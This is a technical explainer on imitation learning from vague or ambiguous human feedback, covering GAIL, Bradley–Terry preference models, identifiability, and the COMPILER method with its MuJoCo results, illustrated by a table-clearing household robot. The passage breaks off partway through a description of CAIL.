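# Imitation Learning from Vague or Ambiguous Human Feedback

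## How machines learn from people, and how feedback can be unclear

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from people who can already do it, rather than from written rules. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace the field to the late 1980s and list ALVINN, which turned camera images directly into driving commands, among its early systems. Researchers have since used the approach for robot arms, video games, medical treatment decisions and text generation. Closely related methods learn from comparisons, corrections or praise. In all these methods, according to Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, the person has a desired behaviour in mind that the machine never observes directly, and each demonstration, nudge of the steering or spoken remark carries some noisy information about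 it.

People often find a task easier to show or to judge than to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table. A programmer would need a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to score good cleaning above bad. A robot trained on a rough formula will often score well while doing the job badly in the person's judgment. Suppose instead that a family teaches a household robot to clear the table after dinner by demonstrating the task and reacting to the robot's attempts.

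### States, policies and rewards

At each step the robot is in some state *s* (where its arms are, what is still on the table) and takes an action *a* (close the gripper, move left). The next state depends on both, and possibly on chance. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function r(s, a) scores actions, perhaps with +1 for setting a plate down in the sink and −10 for dropping a glass. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task. With robot arms, a person usually steers the arm by remote control while the robot records.

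In reinforcement learning, the robot receives rewards and searches by trial and error for a policy that yields a lot of reward. In imitation learning, the robot usually has no reward function and learns from demonstrations instead.

One more definition does a lot of work in this field. The occupancy measure of a policy is how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted:

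ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that a robot following the policy is in state *s* at step *t*. Suppose the robot faces a dirty plate at steps 0 and 2, picks it up with probability 0.8 each time, and γ is 0.9. The occupancy of "plate in front, pick it up" is then 0.8 × (1 + 0.81), or about 1.45.

A policy's expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected total under every possible reward function, including the one the family has in mind but never wrote down. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) also uses an older theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure has recovered the demonstrator's policy.

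### Copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. It trains a policy to predict the person's action in each recorded state, treating that action as correct. A common version minimises the sum of log(1 / π(a | s)) over all recorded state-action pairs, which penalises the policy heavily wherever it gave a low probability to the person's action.

The known weakness of copying demonstrations is drift. If a robot grips a plate a centimetre too far to the left, it enters a state that no demonstration contains, so its next action is worse, and the errors compound. The severity depends on the kind of action. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the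 learner's runs and the demonstrator's is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n, where *N* is the number of candidate policies and *n* the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear in the bound.

That is encouraging for tasks with discrete choices, such as words or chess moves. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system damps disturbances on its own. In the paper's simulations, diffusion policies, which generate actions by a randomised process, drifted less, and committing to several actions at a time helped further.

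In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a real two-armed robot on tasks that included table clearing. It had to move two bowls to a draining basket, passing each from one arm to the other. After training to copy 100 human demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 20% of 30 trials. Further training on recordings of people taking over the controls raised this to 63.3%. The researchers' method reached 100%, but it used information the demonstrations lack. They first trained small controllers by trial and error on the delicate parts of the task, with a reward of one for each success, and then trained the main policy on actions those controllers proposed and scored highly.

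Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), Ho and Ermon's method, attacks drift by comparing whole patterns of behaviour. It adds a second network, the discriminator, whose output D(s, a) estimates the probability that a given pair came from the robot and not from the demonstrator. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The robot acts under its current policy and records the pairs it visits.
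2. An update to the discriminator raises the average of log D on the robot's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) on the demonstrator's, which makes it better at telling the two apart.
3. A reinforcement learning update changes the policy, with log D(s, a) as the cost of each action, so that the robot shifts towards pairs that look like the demonstrator's.

If even the best possible discriminator can do no better than D = ½ everywhere, the two occupancy measures are equal. (Many later authors, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis among them, define D the other way round, with high values for the demonstrator.)

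In Ho and Ermon's tests, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder simulated tasks, at every dataset size. It matched the demonstrator on a simulated humanoid, where behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one simple reaching task. GAIL also needs a lot of practice in the environment, roughly as much as learning the task from rewards.

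The demonstrators in those tests were programs that had already learned to do the task well through reinforcement learning. Family members are not all good at the task. GAIL trains a robot to match the occupancy measure of the recordings, so if a teenager in them leaves half the glasses behind, a robot that matches it perfectly will also leave glasses behind.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

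Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate and easy to judge. The robot can show a family member two clips of itself at work and ask which is better. To turn such answers into a reward function, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item has a hidden score *r*, and

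P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% for an option that scores 1 point higher, and 95% for one that scores 3 points higher. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this model of preferences is still the most common basis for reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train language models.

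Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to clips of one to two seconds. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards of its steps, and a network learns the rewards that best predict people's choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the learned rewards. If a person called two clips equally good, the researchers recorded half a vote for each. If the person could not compare them, they discarded the pair. They also assumed that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted probability of any choice is at most 95%. Without this assumption, the formula would assign a probability near zero to an accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair, and one such answer could distort the scores.

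The model assumes that one ranking underlies all the choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences are sometimes circular, because different qualities decide different comparisons. Someone might prefer a fast clip to a quiet one, the quiet one to a tidy one, and the tidy one to the fast one, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce.

### Bayesian updating

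A learner can also consider several hypotheses at once and update their probabilities as evidence comes in. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

Suppose the robot starts with probability 0.7 that glasses go in the dishwasher and 0.3 that the family washes them by hand. It puts a glass in the dishwasher, and the glass's owner frowns. The designers assume that this person frowns at 60% of wrong placements and, because people frown for many reasons, at 20% of correct ones. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of a frown gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the dishwasher and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for washing by hand. Dividing each by their sum, 0.32, gives about 0.44 and 0.56, so the robot now considers washing by hand slightly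 more likely.

The 20% and the 60% come from the designers' model of the person, not from the frown itself. If the designers had set both at 40%, the robot would have learned nothing from the frown.

### Four kinds of unclear feedback

Random error in human data is a more familiar problem than unclear feedback, and an easier one. Suppose each answer to the question "is this plate clean?" is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of eleven answers is then right 92% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews theoretical results showing that even plain majority voting improves with more annotators. Collecting more of the same data does not fix unclear feedback, which comes in at least four kinds.

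The quality of the examples may be unknown. The robot has 200 recordings of table clearing, some from a careful parent and some from a teenager in a hurry, with no labels showing who made each one. If 40% of the recordings leave the pans unwashed, a robot trained by behaviour cloning will learn to leave them unwashed about 40% of the time. Training on 20,000 such recordings would only make its estimate of that rate more precise.

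Human judgements can be too coarse to distinguish similar options. A person comparing two clips of plates in slightly different stacks may pick one just to finish the task. If such choices are really coin tosses, even a million of them will split about evenly and won't show which stack is better. This assumption is stronger than the Bradley–Terry model's, under which enough comparisons would reveal even a tiny difference in score.

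Feedback can also be unclear because the machine doesn't know what a signal means, even if its sensors detect it perfectly. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a robot can detect whether its teacher is pointing left or right, but has no information about which action each gesture stands for.

Finally, several aims can explain the same behaviour. Every evening the parent takes the knives away first, perhaps because a toddler is at the table or because the knives lie nearest the door. Observing one dinner without the toddler might show which explanation is right, but observing another month of identical dinners will not.

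### Two buttons

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. The most troublesome failure of identifiability in this field can arise even when people have only two buttons for giving feedback.

The family gives the robot a remote control with a left and a right button, one for "good" and one for "bad", and forgets to tell it which is which. The robot tries two places for the glasses. After the dishwasher, people press left 90% of the time; after the sink, they press left 10% of the time. Two readings fit, each with a 10% rate of mistaken presses:

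| Left button means | Glasses belong | Left presses predicted after dishwasher | Left presses predicted after sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | In the dishwasher | 90% | 10% |
| Bad | In the sink | 90% | 10% |

Both hypotheses make the same predictions, so Bayesian updating multiplies their probabilities by the same number after every press. A robot that starts at 50–50 is still at 50–50 after a million presses. If it settles on the wrong reading, it has made an inversion, reading good as bad and bad as good, and the data contain no evidence of the mistake.

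*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) gives the general version. Any situation with rewards between 0 and 1 has a mirror image in which every reward *R* becomes 1 − *R* but the feedback is exactly the same. No algorithm can tell the two apart without extra information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) proves more broadly that learning to act well from spoken or written feedback is impossible if nothing connects the feedback to the reward.

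Some failures of identifiability do little harm. Adding 5 to every Bradley–Terry score changes no predicted choice, so the true zero point can't be recovered from comparisons. But if all the runs are the same length, the best policy doesn't change either. Inverted scores, by contrast, make the robot seek out what the family dislikes.

Ruling out an inversion requires an extra assumption. *Blind Multiclass Ensemble Classification* (2017), which combines many annotators' answers without access to any correct ones, assumes that most annotators do better than chance. For the two buttons, the designers might assume that a beginner robot gets most things wrong, so the button people press more often must mean "bad". This works if the robot starts out clumsy, but a robot that was good at the task from the start would receive mostly praise, interpret it as blame, and learn to put the glasses in the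 wrong place.

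## Comparisons that are reliable only when the difference is large

In *Imitation Learning from Vague Feedback*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study what they call vaguely pairwise imitation learning, in which the learner has only comparisons that are reliable when two demonstrations differ greatly in quality and worthless otherwise. For example, a grandparent watching recordings of table clearing can easily tell a careful parent from a hurried teenager, but can only guess which of two recordings of the same person is better.

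The learner doesn't know who made each recording or which comparisons were guesses. Cai and colleagues' method can still work when only one recording in ten comes from an expert. Methods that don't use comparisons have usually needed a much larger share of expert recordings. For example, *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that experts supplied more than half of the data.

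### How the two piles form

The method starts with a pool of demonstrations. A fraction α, the expert share, comes from an expert policy, and the rest comes from one or more non-expert policies, which the method treats as one group. The annotator repeatedly draws two demonstrations at random and puts one on a "better" pile and the other on a "worse" pile. If only one comes from the expert policy, it always goes on the better pile. If both or neither do, each is equally likely to go on the better pile.

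The expert share of each pile follows from counting the pairs. Both demonstrations are experts' with probability α², both are non-experts' with probability (1 − α)², and the pair is mixed with probability 2α(1 − α). A demonstration on the better pile is an expert's if the pair was mixed or all-expert, so the expert share there is

α² + 2α(1 − α) = 2α − α²

An expert's demonstration ends up in the worse pile only when both demonstrations in the pair are from experts, so the expert share of that pile is α². With α = 0.3, 9% of pairs are all-expert, 42% are mixed and 49% contain no expert demonstration. Expert demonstrations therefore make up 51% of the better pile (9% + 42%) and 9% of the worse pile.

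An annotator who could answer "can't tell" would make the whole problem disappear. Setting aside the 58% of pairs that come from a single source would leave only correctly sorted ones, and ordinary GAIL could learn from a better pile of pure expert data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and split the unclear pairs at random on purpose, because they want to study the contamination. Their method is therefore for data in which people had to choose and nobody recorded the guesses. (Learning from annotators who openly decline to choose is a different problem.)

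### Subtracting one pile from the other

Multiplying an occupancy measure by 1 − γ makes it sum to one, so that it becomes a probability distribution over state-action pairs. Let p_E be this distribution for the expert, p_N for the non-experts, and p₊ and p₋ for the better and worse piles. The expert shares give two equations:

p₊ = (2α − α²) p_E + (1 − α)² p_N

p₋ = α² p_E + (1 − α²) p_N

The learner can measure the left-hand sides. If it also knows α, it has two equations in two unknowns, and the solution for the expert is

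p_E = (1 + α)/(2α) × p₊ − (1 − α)/(2α) × p₋

With α = 0.3, the frequency of a behaviour in the expert's recordings is 2.17 times its frequency in the better pile minus 1.17 times its frequency in the worse. Suppose the parent soaks the pans in 80% of recordings and the teenager in 10%. Soaking then appears in 45.7% of the better pile (0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.1) and 16.3% of the worse. The learner has only these two figures, but 2.17 × 45.7% − 1.17 × 16.3% gives the parent's 80%.

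Recovering the rate this way increases the sampling error. If the two piles' measured rates have independent errors of the same typical size, the recovered rate's error is about 2.5 times that size at α = 0.3. At α = 0.1, the multipliers are 5.5 and 4.5, and the error is about seven times that size. A small expert share makes the problem harder mainly because the piles become so alike that the learner has to magnify a slight difference between them.

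### Estimating the expert share

In practice nobody is likely to know α. The learner can work it out from mistakes that only non-experts make. Suppose the parent never leaves a pan on the stove and the teenager does so half the time. Pans are then left out in 24.5% of the better pile and 45.5% of the worse, a ratio of 0.538. For any behaviour that is exclusive to non-experts, this ratio equals their share of the better pile divided by their share of the worse:

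β₁ = (1 − α)² / (1 − α²) = (1 − α)/(1 + α)

Solving for α gives (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), which is 0.30 here. How often the teenager forgets the pans doesn't matter, because that rate cancels.

A real learner has no list of exclusive mistakes, so Cai and colleagues turn the task into a standard statistical problem, mixture proportion estimation. There, a distribution U is a blend of two others, U = βP + (1 − β)N, and the statistician has samples of U and P but none of N. The two pile equations can take this form:

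p₊ = β₁ p₋ + (1 − β₁) p_E

The better pile is U, the worse pile is P, and the unseen expert is N. At α = 0.3, the better pile is a mixture of 54% worse pile and 46% pure expert.

Without some assumption about N, the data don't determine β, because lowering β and moving the leftover part of P into N leaves the blend unchanged (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023, *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*). Estimation methods therefore look for the largest β that fits, which is the lowest value of the ratio U/P. This is the true β if N is irreducible with respect to P, meaning that N can't be written as a blend containing some P.

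For the table-clearing robot, irreducibility means that the expert's behaviour contains no fixed share of worse-pile behaviour. This holds if non-experts sometimes take a kind of action that experts never take. Cai and colleagues state a stronger condition, mutual irreducibility, which also requires that non-expert behaviour contain no fixed share of expert behaviour. But their proof identifies β₁ using only the condition on the expert, so experts don't have to do anything that non-experts never do.

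#### Why one estimate runs slightly low and the other far too high

The learner could also reverse the roles and look for behaviour that only experts show. The equation is then p₋ = β₂ p₊ + (1 − β₂) p_N, with β₂ = α/(2 − α) and α = 2β₂/(1 + β₂). With unlimited data and mutual irreducibility, both calculations give the correct α.

They go wrong in opposite directions, because estimates of β tend to be too high. One reason is overlap. Zhu and colleagues show that if irreducibility fails, the largest β that fits is above the true one, however much data there is. Overestimating β₁ makes the estimate of α too low, while overestimating β₂ makes it too high.

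The sizes of the errors differ a great deal. Suppose no behaviour is fully exclusive. The most telling mistake appears in 50% of non-expert recordings and 5% of expert ones, and the most telling skill appears in 50% of expert recordings and 5% of non-expert ones. With unlimited data, the estimates would be:

| True α | Estimate from the mistake (β₁) | Estimate from the skill (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
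| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The reason is that experts make up very little of the worse pile, only 1% at α = 0.1. The learner has to measure that 1% through the skill, and the occasional successes of the other 99% outweigh it. Both piles contain many non-experts, so the same overlap barely affects the comparison of mistakes. Cai and colleagues, who use β₁, saw this pattern on all four of their test tasks. The β₁ estimate was accurate or slightly low, and the β₂ estimate was far too high, especially at small α.

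#### Finding the telling behaviour

Cai and colleagues try two existing estimators. The easier one to picture is best bin estimation, from *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021). A classifier first scores how typical each state-action pair is of one pile or the other. The method then takes a slice of the pairs most typical of P, here the worse pile, and divides the share of the better pile that falls in the slice by the share of the worse pile that does. If the slice contains only non-expert behaviour, this ratio is β₁. A narrow slice is purer but holds fewer examples, so the method picks the slice with the lowest upper confidence limit on the ratio. Garg and colleagues prove that any expert behaviour left in the slice raises the estimate in proportion to its share, while the random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

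Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016) present the other estimator in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*. It subtracts more and more of P from U and checks whether the remainder could still be a distribution. The estimate is the proportion subtracted when it no longer could. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one version of this method does not underestimate the true proportion, so any error is again on the high side.

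Both estimators depend on a good classifier, and heavily mixed piles are poor training data for one. Cai and colleagues therefore alternate between the two jobs:

1. They train a classifier to tell the better pile from the worse and score every state-action pair with it.
2. They estimate β₁ from the scores and convert it into an estimate α̂.
3. From the better pile they keep the top-scoring 2α̂ − α̂² of the data, which should be the expert part. From the worse pile they keep the bottom-scoring 1 − α̂², which should be the non-expert part.
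4. They train the classifier again on what remains.

Overestimating α is especially harmful in this loop. If α is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.5, the third step discards 25% of the worse pile when only 1% of it is expert data. Cai and colleagues argue that this removes the little expert data that the β₂ estimate depends on, which raises the next estimate further.

If experts occasionally make every kind of mistake, the estimate stays biased. Zhu and colleagues have a remedy, but it requires additional outside knowledge, namely an upper limit, for at least some of the data, on the probability that an item came from P. The limit has to be tight somewhere. The method uses this limit to discard part of the blend before estimating β. Correct source labels for one limited kind of situation could provide such a limit.

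### Training the robot without a negative term

Once the learner has α, or an estimate of it, it could put the formula for p_E straight into GAIL. At α = 0.3, the discriminator would then try to maximise

average of log D on the robot's pairs + 2.17 × average of log(1 − D) on the better pile − 1.17 × average of log(1 − D) on the worse pile

The last term encourages overfitting. As D approaches 1, log(1 − D) falls towards minus infinity, and the minus sign in front makes the term grow without limit, which rewards the network for pushing D towards 1. With infinite data the network would gain nothing by this, because every pair on the worse pile also occurs often enough on the better pile to cancel the gain. In a finite sample, some pairs on the worse pile have no counterpart, and a large network can memorise them and push D towards 1 there. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification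 from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (2019) documents the same problem in ordinary classification, where severe overfitting began when the training loss went negative, whatever the dataset, model or optimiser.

Cai and colleagues move the subtracted term to the other side of the equation:

p₊ = 2α/(1 + α) × p_E + (1 − α)/(1 + α) × p₋

Their algorithm blends the robot's own behaviour with the worse pile, and trains the robot until the discriminator can't tell the blend from the better pile. At α = 0.3 the blend is 46% robot and 54% worse pile. The worse pile already supplies all the non-expert behaviour that the better pile contains, so the robot has to supply the expert part. The discriminator now maximises

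2α × average of log D on the robot's pairs + (1 − α) × average of log D on the worse pile + (1 + α) × average of log(1 − D) on the better pile

All three weights are positive and the total cannot exceed zero, so memorising the worse pile no longer brings an unlimited bonus. The rest of training is the same as in GAIL, with −log D(s, a) as the robot's reward. Setting α = 1 removes the worse pile and leaves ordinary GAIL on the better pile. The algorithm is called COMPILER when α is given and COMPILER-E when it estimates α.

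They also prove an error bound, and it covers less than a reader might hope. It takes one fixed policy and compares the discriminator trained on finite data with the best discriminator that unlimited data would give. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between their objective values is at most a term that grows with the flexibility of the discriminator network plus

4B √log(6/δ) × (1/√n_θ + 1/√n₊ + 1/√n₋)

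Here *n*_θ, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of trajectories from the robot, the better pile and the worse pile, and *B* bounds the size of the logarithms. With enough data, the discriminator is therefore close to optimal at any given point in training. The theorem does not show that alternating between discriminator and policy ends at the expert's policy, and it does not bound how much reward the final policy loses. It also assumes that α is known. If α is wrong, more data brings the discriminator closer to the best one for the wrong target.

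### Results on simulated bodies

Cai and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d, four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator in which a simple jointed body has to move forward. The demonstrators for each task were one strong program and two weak ones, all trained by reinforcement learning. The gaps in quality were large. On Hopper, the strong program averaged a return (total reward per episode) of 3,606, and the weak ones averaged 1,142 and 1,818. On Walker2d, the strong program averaged 3,204, and the weak ones 411 and 767.

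Each pool held 100 trajectories, with α from 0.1 to 0.5, and the researchers trained every method with five random seeds. Behaviour cloning and plain GAIL learned from the better pile alone. T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations, treated every trajectory in the better pile as better than every trajectory in the worse one. CAIL, which weights demonstrations by estimated quality, received true quality labels for 5% of the trajectories. The researchers also ran GAIL on expert data only, as an upper bound. The table gives mean returns, using the best bin estimator for COMPILER-E.

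| Task | α | GAIL, expert data only | GAIL | T-REX | CAIL | COMPILER | COMPILER-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 1,195 | 862 | −308 | 729 | 923 | 893 |
| | 0.3 | 1,150 | 664 | −595 | 727 | 1,109 | 1,086 |
| | 0.5 | 1,179 | 834 | −559 | 1,024 | 1,176 | 1,171 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 3,205 | 2,890 | 2,778 | 1,663 | 2,968 | 3,305 |
| | 0.3 | 3,009 | 2,688 | 2,567 | 2,600 | 3,343 | 3,432 |
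| | 0.5 | 3,208 | 3,059 | 2,526 | 3,613 | 3,369 | 3,340 |
| Swimmer | 0.1 | 100 | 75 | 7 | 50 | 99 | 90 |
| | 0.3 | 101 | 88 | 15 | 78 | 101 | 101 |
| | 0.5 | 99 | 96 | 1 | 102 | 100 | 102 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 3,470 | 2,884 | 1,007 | 2,024 | 3,343 | 3,365 |
| | 0.3 | 3,424 | 2,751 | 1,845 | 3,261 | 3,401 | 3,583 |
| | 0.5 | 3,328 | 2,936 | 2,091 | 3,164 | 3,669 | 3,650 |

COMPILER came close to or passed the ceiling in almost every setting. Its clearest shortfall was on HalfCheetah at α = 0.1, where it reached 77% of the ceiling. Estimating α reduced performance little, but the choice of estimator made more difference. On HalfCheetah at α = 0.2, COMPILER-E scored 993 with best bin estimation and 827 with the kernel method. CAIL did better than COMPILER on Hopper at α = 0.5, but it was given some true labels and did badly when experts were rare.

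HalfCheetah and Swimmer are the more convincing tests. On Hopper at α = 0.1, 81% of the better pile comes from the weak programs. If both contributed equally, the pile's average return is about 1,900, yet plain GAIL scored 2,890 by imitating it. A likely reason is that the reward, −log D, is never negative and a Hopper or Walker2d episode ends when the body falls, so a robot collects more reward by staying upright. HalfCheetah and Swimmer episodes don't end early, and on HalfCheetah at α = 0.3, COMPILER scored 1,109 to plain GAIL's 664.

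T-REX's poor scores are weak evidence for Cai and colleagues' conclusion that preference-based methods can't handle vague comparisons. At α = 0.3, if one trajectory is drawn at random from each pile, the pair has an expert on the correct side and a non-expert on the other 46% of the time, and the reverse 4% of the time. The remaining pairs contain two expert or two non-expert trajectories and shouldn't bias the scores. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ought to rank experts above non-experts. Yet T-REX scored below −300 on HalfCheetah at every α, while the weakest demonstrator there averaged 533. Behaviour cloning also scored below zero on HalfCheetah at every α. Something besides vagueness probably went wrong, and the researchers ran T-REX with its default settings.

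### When the annotator is a person

In these experiments, the researchers filled the piles directly, in exactly the proportions that the theory gives, without using human annotators or simulating individual comparisons. With α = 0.3, that meant putting 51 expert trajectories on the better pile from a pool of only 30, so some appeared more than once. The results show that the algorithm works if the piles have the assumed composition, but not whether people would produce such piles.

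Cai and colleagues do report a robustness test, which they present as evidence that the method can cope with human error. They added noise of up to 5% to the value of α at α = 0.5, and COMPILER kept at least 96% of its normal performance. Putting a wrong value α̂ into the formula for p_E shows why this test was mild. The expert's weight in the result is

α + α(1 − α)/α̂

which is 1 when α̂ = α. If α is 0.5 and the learner believes 0.55, the target is still 95% expert. If α is 0.1 and the learner believes 0.15, the same absolute error gives a target that is only 70% expert. The researchers tested the value of α at which a fixed error does least harm, out of the five they used.

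Wrong labels are a separate problem from a wrong α. Suppose the grandparent gets 10% of the mixed pairs backwards. At α = 0.3, the better pile is then 46.8% expert and the worse pile 13.2%. Even with the correct α, COMPILER's target would be 14% non-expert.

In principle, COMPILER-E should do better here than the version given the true expert share. Mistakes that only non-experts make now appear in the better pile at 0.613 times their rate in the worse pile, which gives an α̂ of 0.24. This is wrong as an estimate of the expert share, but α̂ only sets how much of the worse pile the learner subtracts, and 0.24 gives the right amount. Subtracting 1.58 times the worse pile, which is 13.2% expert, from 2.58 times the better pile, which is 46.8% expert, leaves data that is 100% expert.

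This follows from a more general result proved in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013). Two contaminated samples determine both pure distributions, even when the contamination rates are unknown and unequal, if the pure distributions are mutually irreducible and the rates add up to less than one. The condition on the rates rules out an inversion, and it holds for the grandparent's piles as long as fewer than half of the mixed pairs come out backwards.

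So vaguely pairwise learning should work without a flawless annotator or a known α, as long as there is some mistake that experts never make and the annotator is right more often than wrong about mixed pairs. Cai and colleagues didn't test this. Their loop also uses α̂ to decide how much data to discard, so label errors could still hurt the classifier.

Estimating α isn't enough if the annotator is more discerning than the theory assumes. The theory needs both piles to contain the same mixture of non-experts, so the choice between two non-experts has to be random. But people's accuracy seems to rise gradually as the difference between the options grows. In *S-EPOA* (2024), human labellers watched pairs of clips from simulated tasks, and their choices matched the true ranking less often as the difference in return shrank. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*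 (2024) simulates annotators in this way, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference multiplied by a number that sets how careful the annotator is.

Now suppose that half of the non-expert recordings come from the teenager and half from a six-year-old, and that the grandparent always prefers the teenager's. With α = 0.3, the piles are:

| Source | Better pile | Worse pile |
|---|---|---|
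| Parent | 51% | 9% |
| Teenager | 37% | 33% |
| Six-year-old | 12% | 58% |

Mistakes that only the six-year-old makes now have the lowest ratio between the piles. COMPILER-E would subtract just enough of the worse pile to remove the six-year-old. The robot would then imitate the parent 62% of the time and the teenager 38%, even though the grandparent has given more information than a coin toss would. The same problem may affect the experiments. A person watching Hopper might well see the difference between a program that scores 1,142 and one that scores 1,818, but the piles were simulated as if the two were indistinguishable.

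Cai and colleagues left noisy and multiple annotators to future work. Researchers have since made progress on wrong labels, mostly by learning rewards from preferences instead of from piles. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward networks that filter out suspicious labels for one another, and also uses a few expert demonstrations. It reports high success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks with up to 40% of the labels wrong. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) is closer to the two-pile approach. It learns a single summary of all the preferred trajectories and rewards the robot for resembling it, so no single comparison affects the reward much.

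Learning from several annotators at once is harder. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) combines comparisons from people of unknown reliability, assuming that most of them share one underlying reward function, and tries to detect minorities who want something else. The methods in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) had learned from simulated annotators who always preferred the trajectory with the higher reward. On real crowd-sourced labels, none of them predicted people's choices well, and choosing which questions to ask worked no better than asking at random. The researchers suspect that the crowd held several conflicting preferences, in which case the trajectories labelled better would not reflect a single expert.

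Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, use no annotator comparisons. Their method groups the data by demonstrator and relies on differences in skill between demonstrators to separate good behaviour from bad. Because the data isn't already sorted into better and worse, the method could mistake good behaviour for bad and bad for good, so the researchers ask an expert to label a handful of examples to rule this out.

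## Demonstrators of unknown and unequal skill

The vaguely pairwise method requires someone to compare recordings, but often nobody has done so. The household robot might have recordings from six people, each labeled with the person's name, but no indication of whose table clearing is worth copying. A developer who crowdsources demonstrations has much the same problem.

Knowing who gave each demonstration isn't enough to tell who is more skilled. If a parent soaks the pans in 80% of recordings and a teenager does so in 10%, the robot can detect the difference, but the recordings are equally consistent with soaking being right or wrong. To resolve this, researchers have either asked people for a few judgements or made assumptions about what poor demonstrations look like.

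### Asking for a few judgements

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, add confidence scores to part of the data. The score of a state-action pair, r(s, a), is the probability that it came from the expert policy and not from a non-expert one. If p is the distribution of the whole pool and α its expert share, Bayes' rule gives the expert's distribution:

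p_E(s, a) = r(s, a) × p(s, a) / α

With α = 0.3, soaking appears in 31% of the pool (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1). Its confidence score is 0.24/0.31, or 0.774. Multiplying that score by 31% and dividing by 0.3 recovers the parent's 80%. The average score across the pool equals α, so the learner can estimate α as well.

Wu and colleagues turn this formula into two algorithms. The first, 2IWIL, trains a classifier on the scored data, uses it to predict scores for the rest, and then runs GAIL with each pair weighted by r/α. The second, IC-GAIL, skips the prediction step and blends data as COMPILER does. It replaces the worse pile with the scored data, weighted by 1 − r to represent the non-experts, and the better pile with the whole pool. In simulated tasks where a third of the data was optimal and 20% of the data had scores, both algorithms clearly beat GAIL trained on the whole pool, though by less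 on Walker2d.

Those scores came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on the demonstrations beforehand, not from people. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm on the Ant task, in which a four-legged body has to run forward, but that noise averaged zero, and people's errors may not. A labeller who halves every score causes no trouble, because the estimate of α halves too. But a labeller who adds 0.2 to every score raises the estimate of α from 0.3 to 0.5, and the robot then learns to soak the pans 60% of the time instead of 80%.

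A ranking avoids this problem, since a generous judge and a strict one can agree on the order. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, ask for a ranking of only 5% of the trajectories. Their method, CAIL, gives every state-action pair an adjustable weight and repeats three steps:

1. An imitation learner takes a trial training step on the weighted data. The learner is AIRL, a relative of GAIL that also produces a reward function.
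2. CAIL checks whether the new reward function puts the ranked trajectories in the right order, and changes the weights in the direction that would have reduced the errors.
3. The learner takes its real training step with the new weights.

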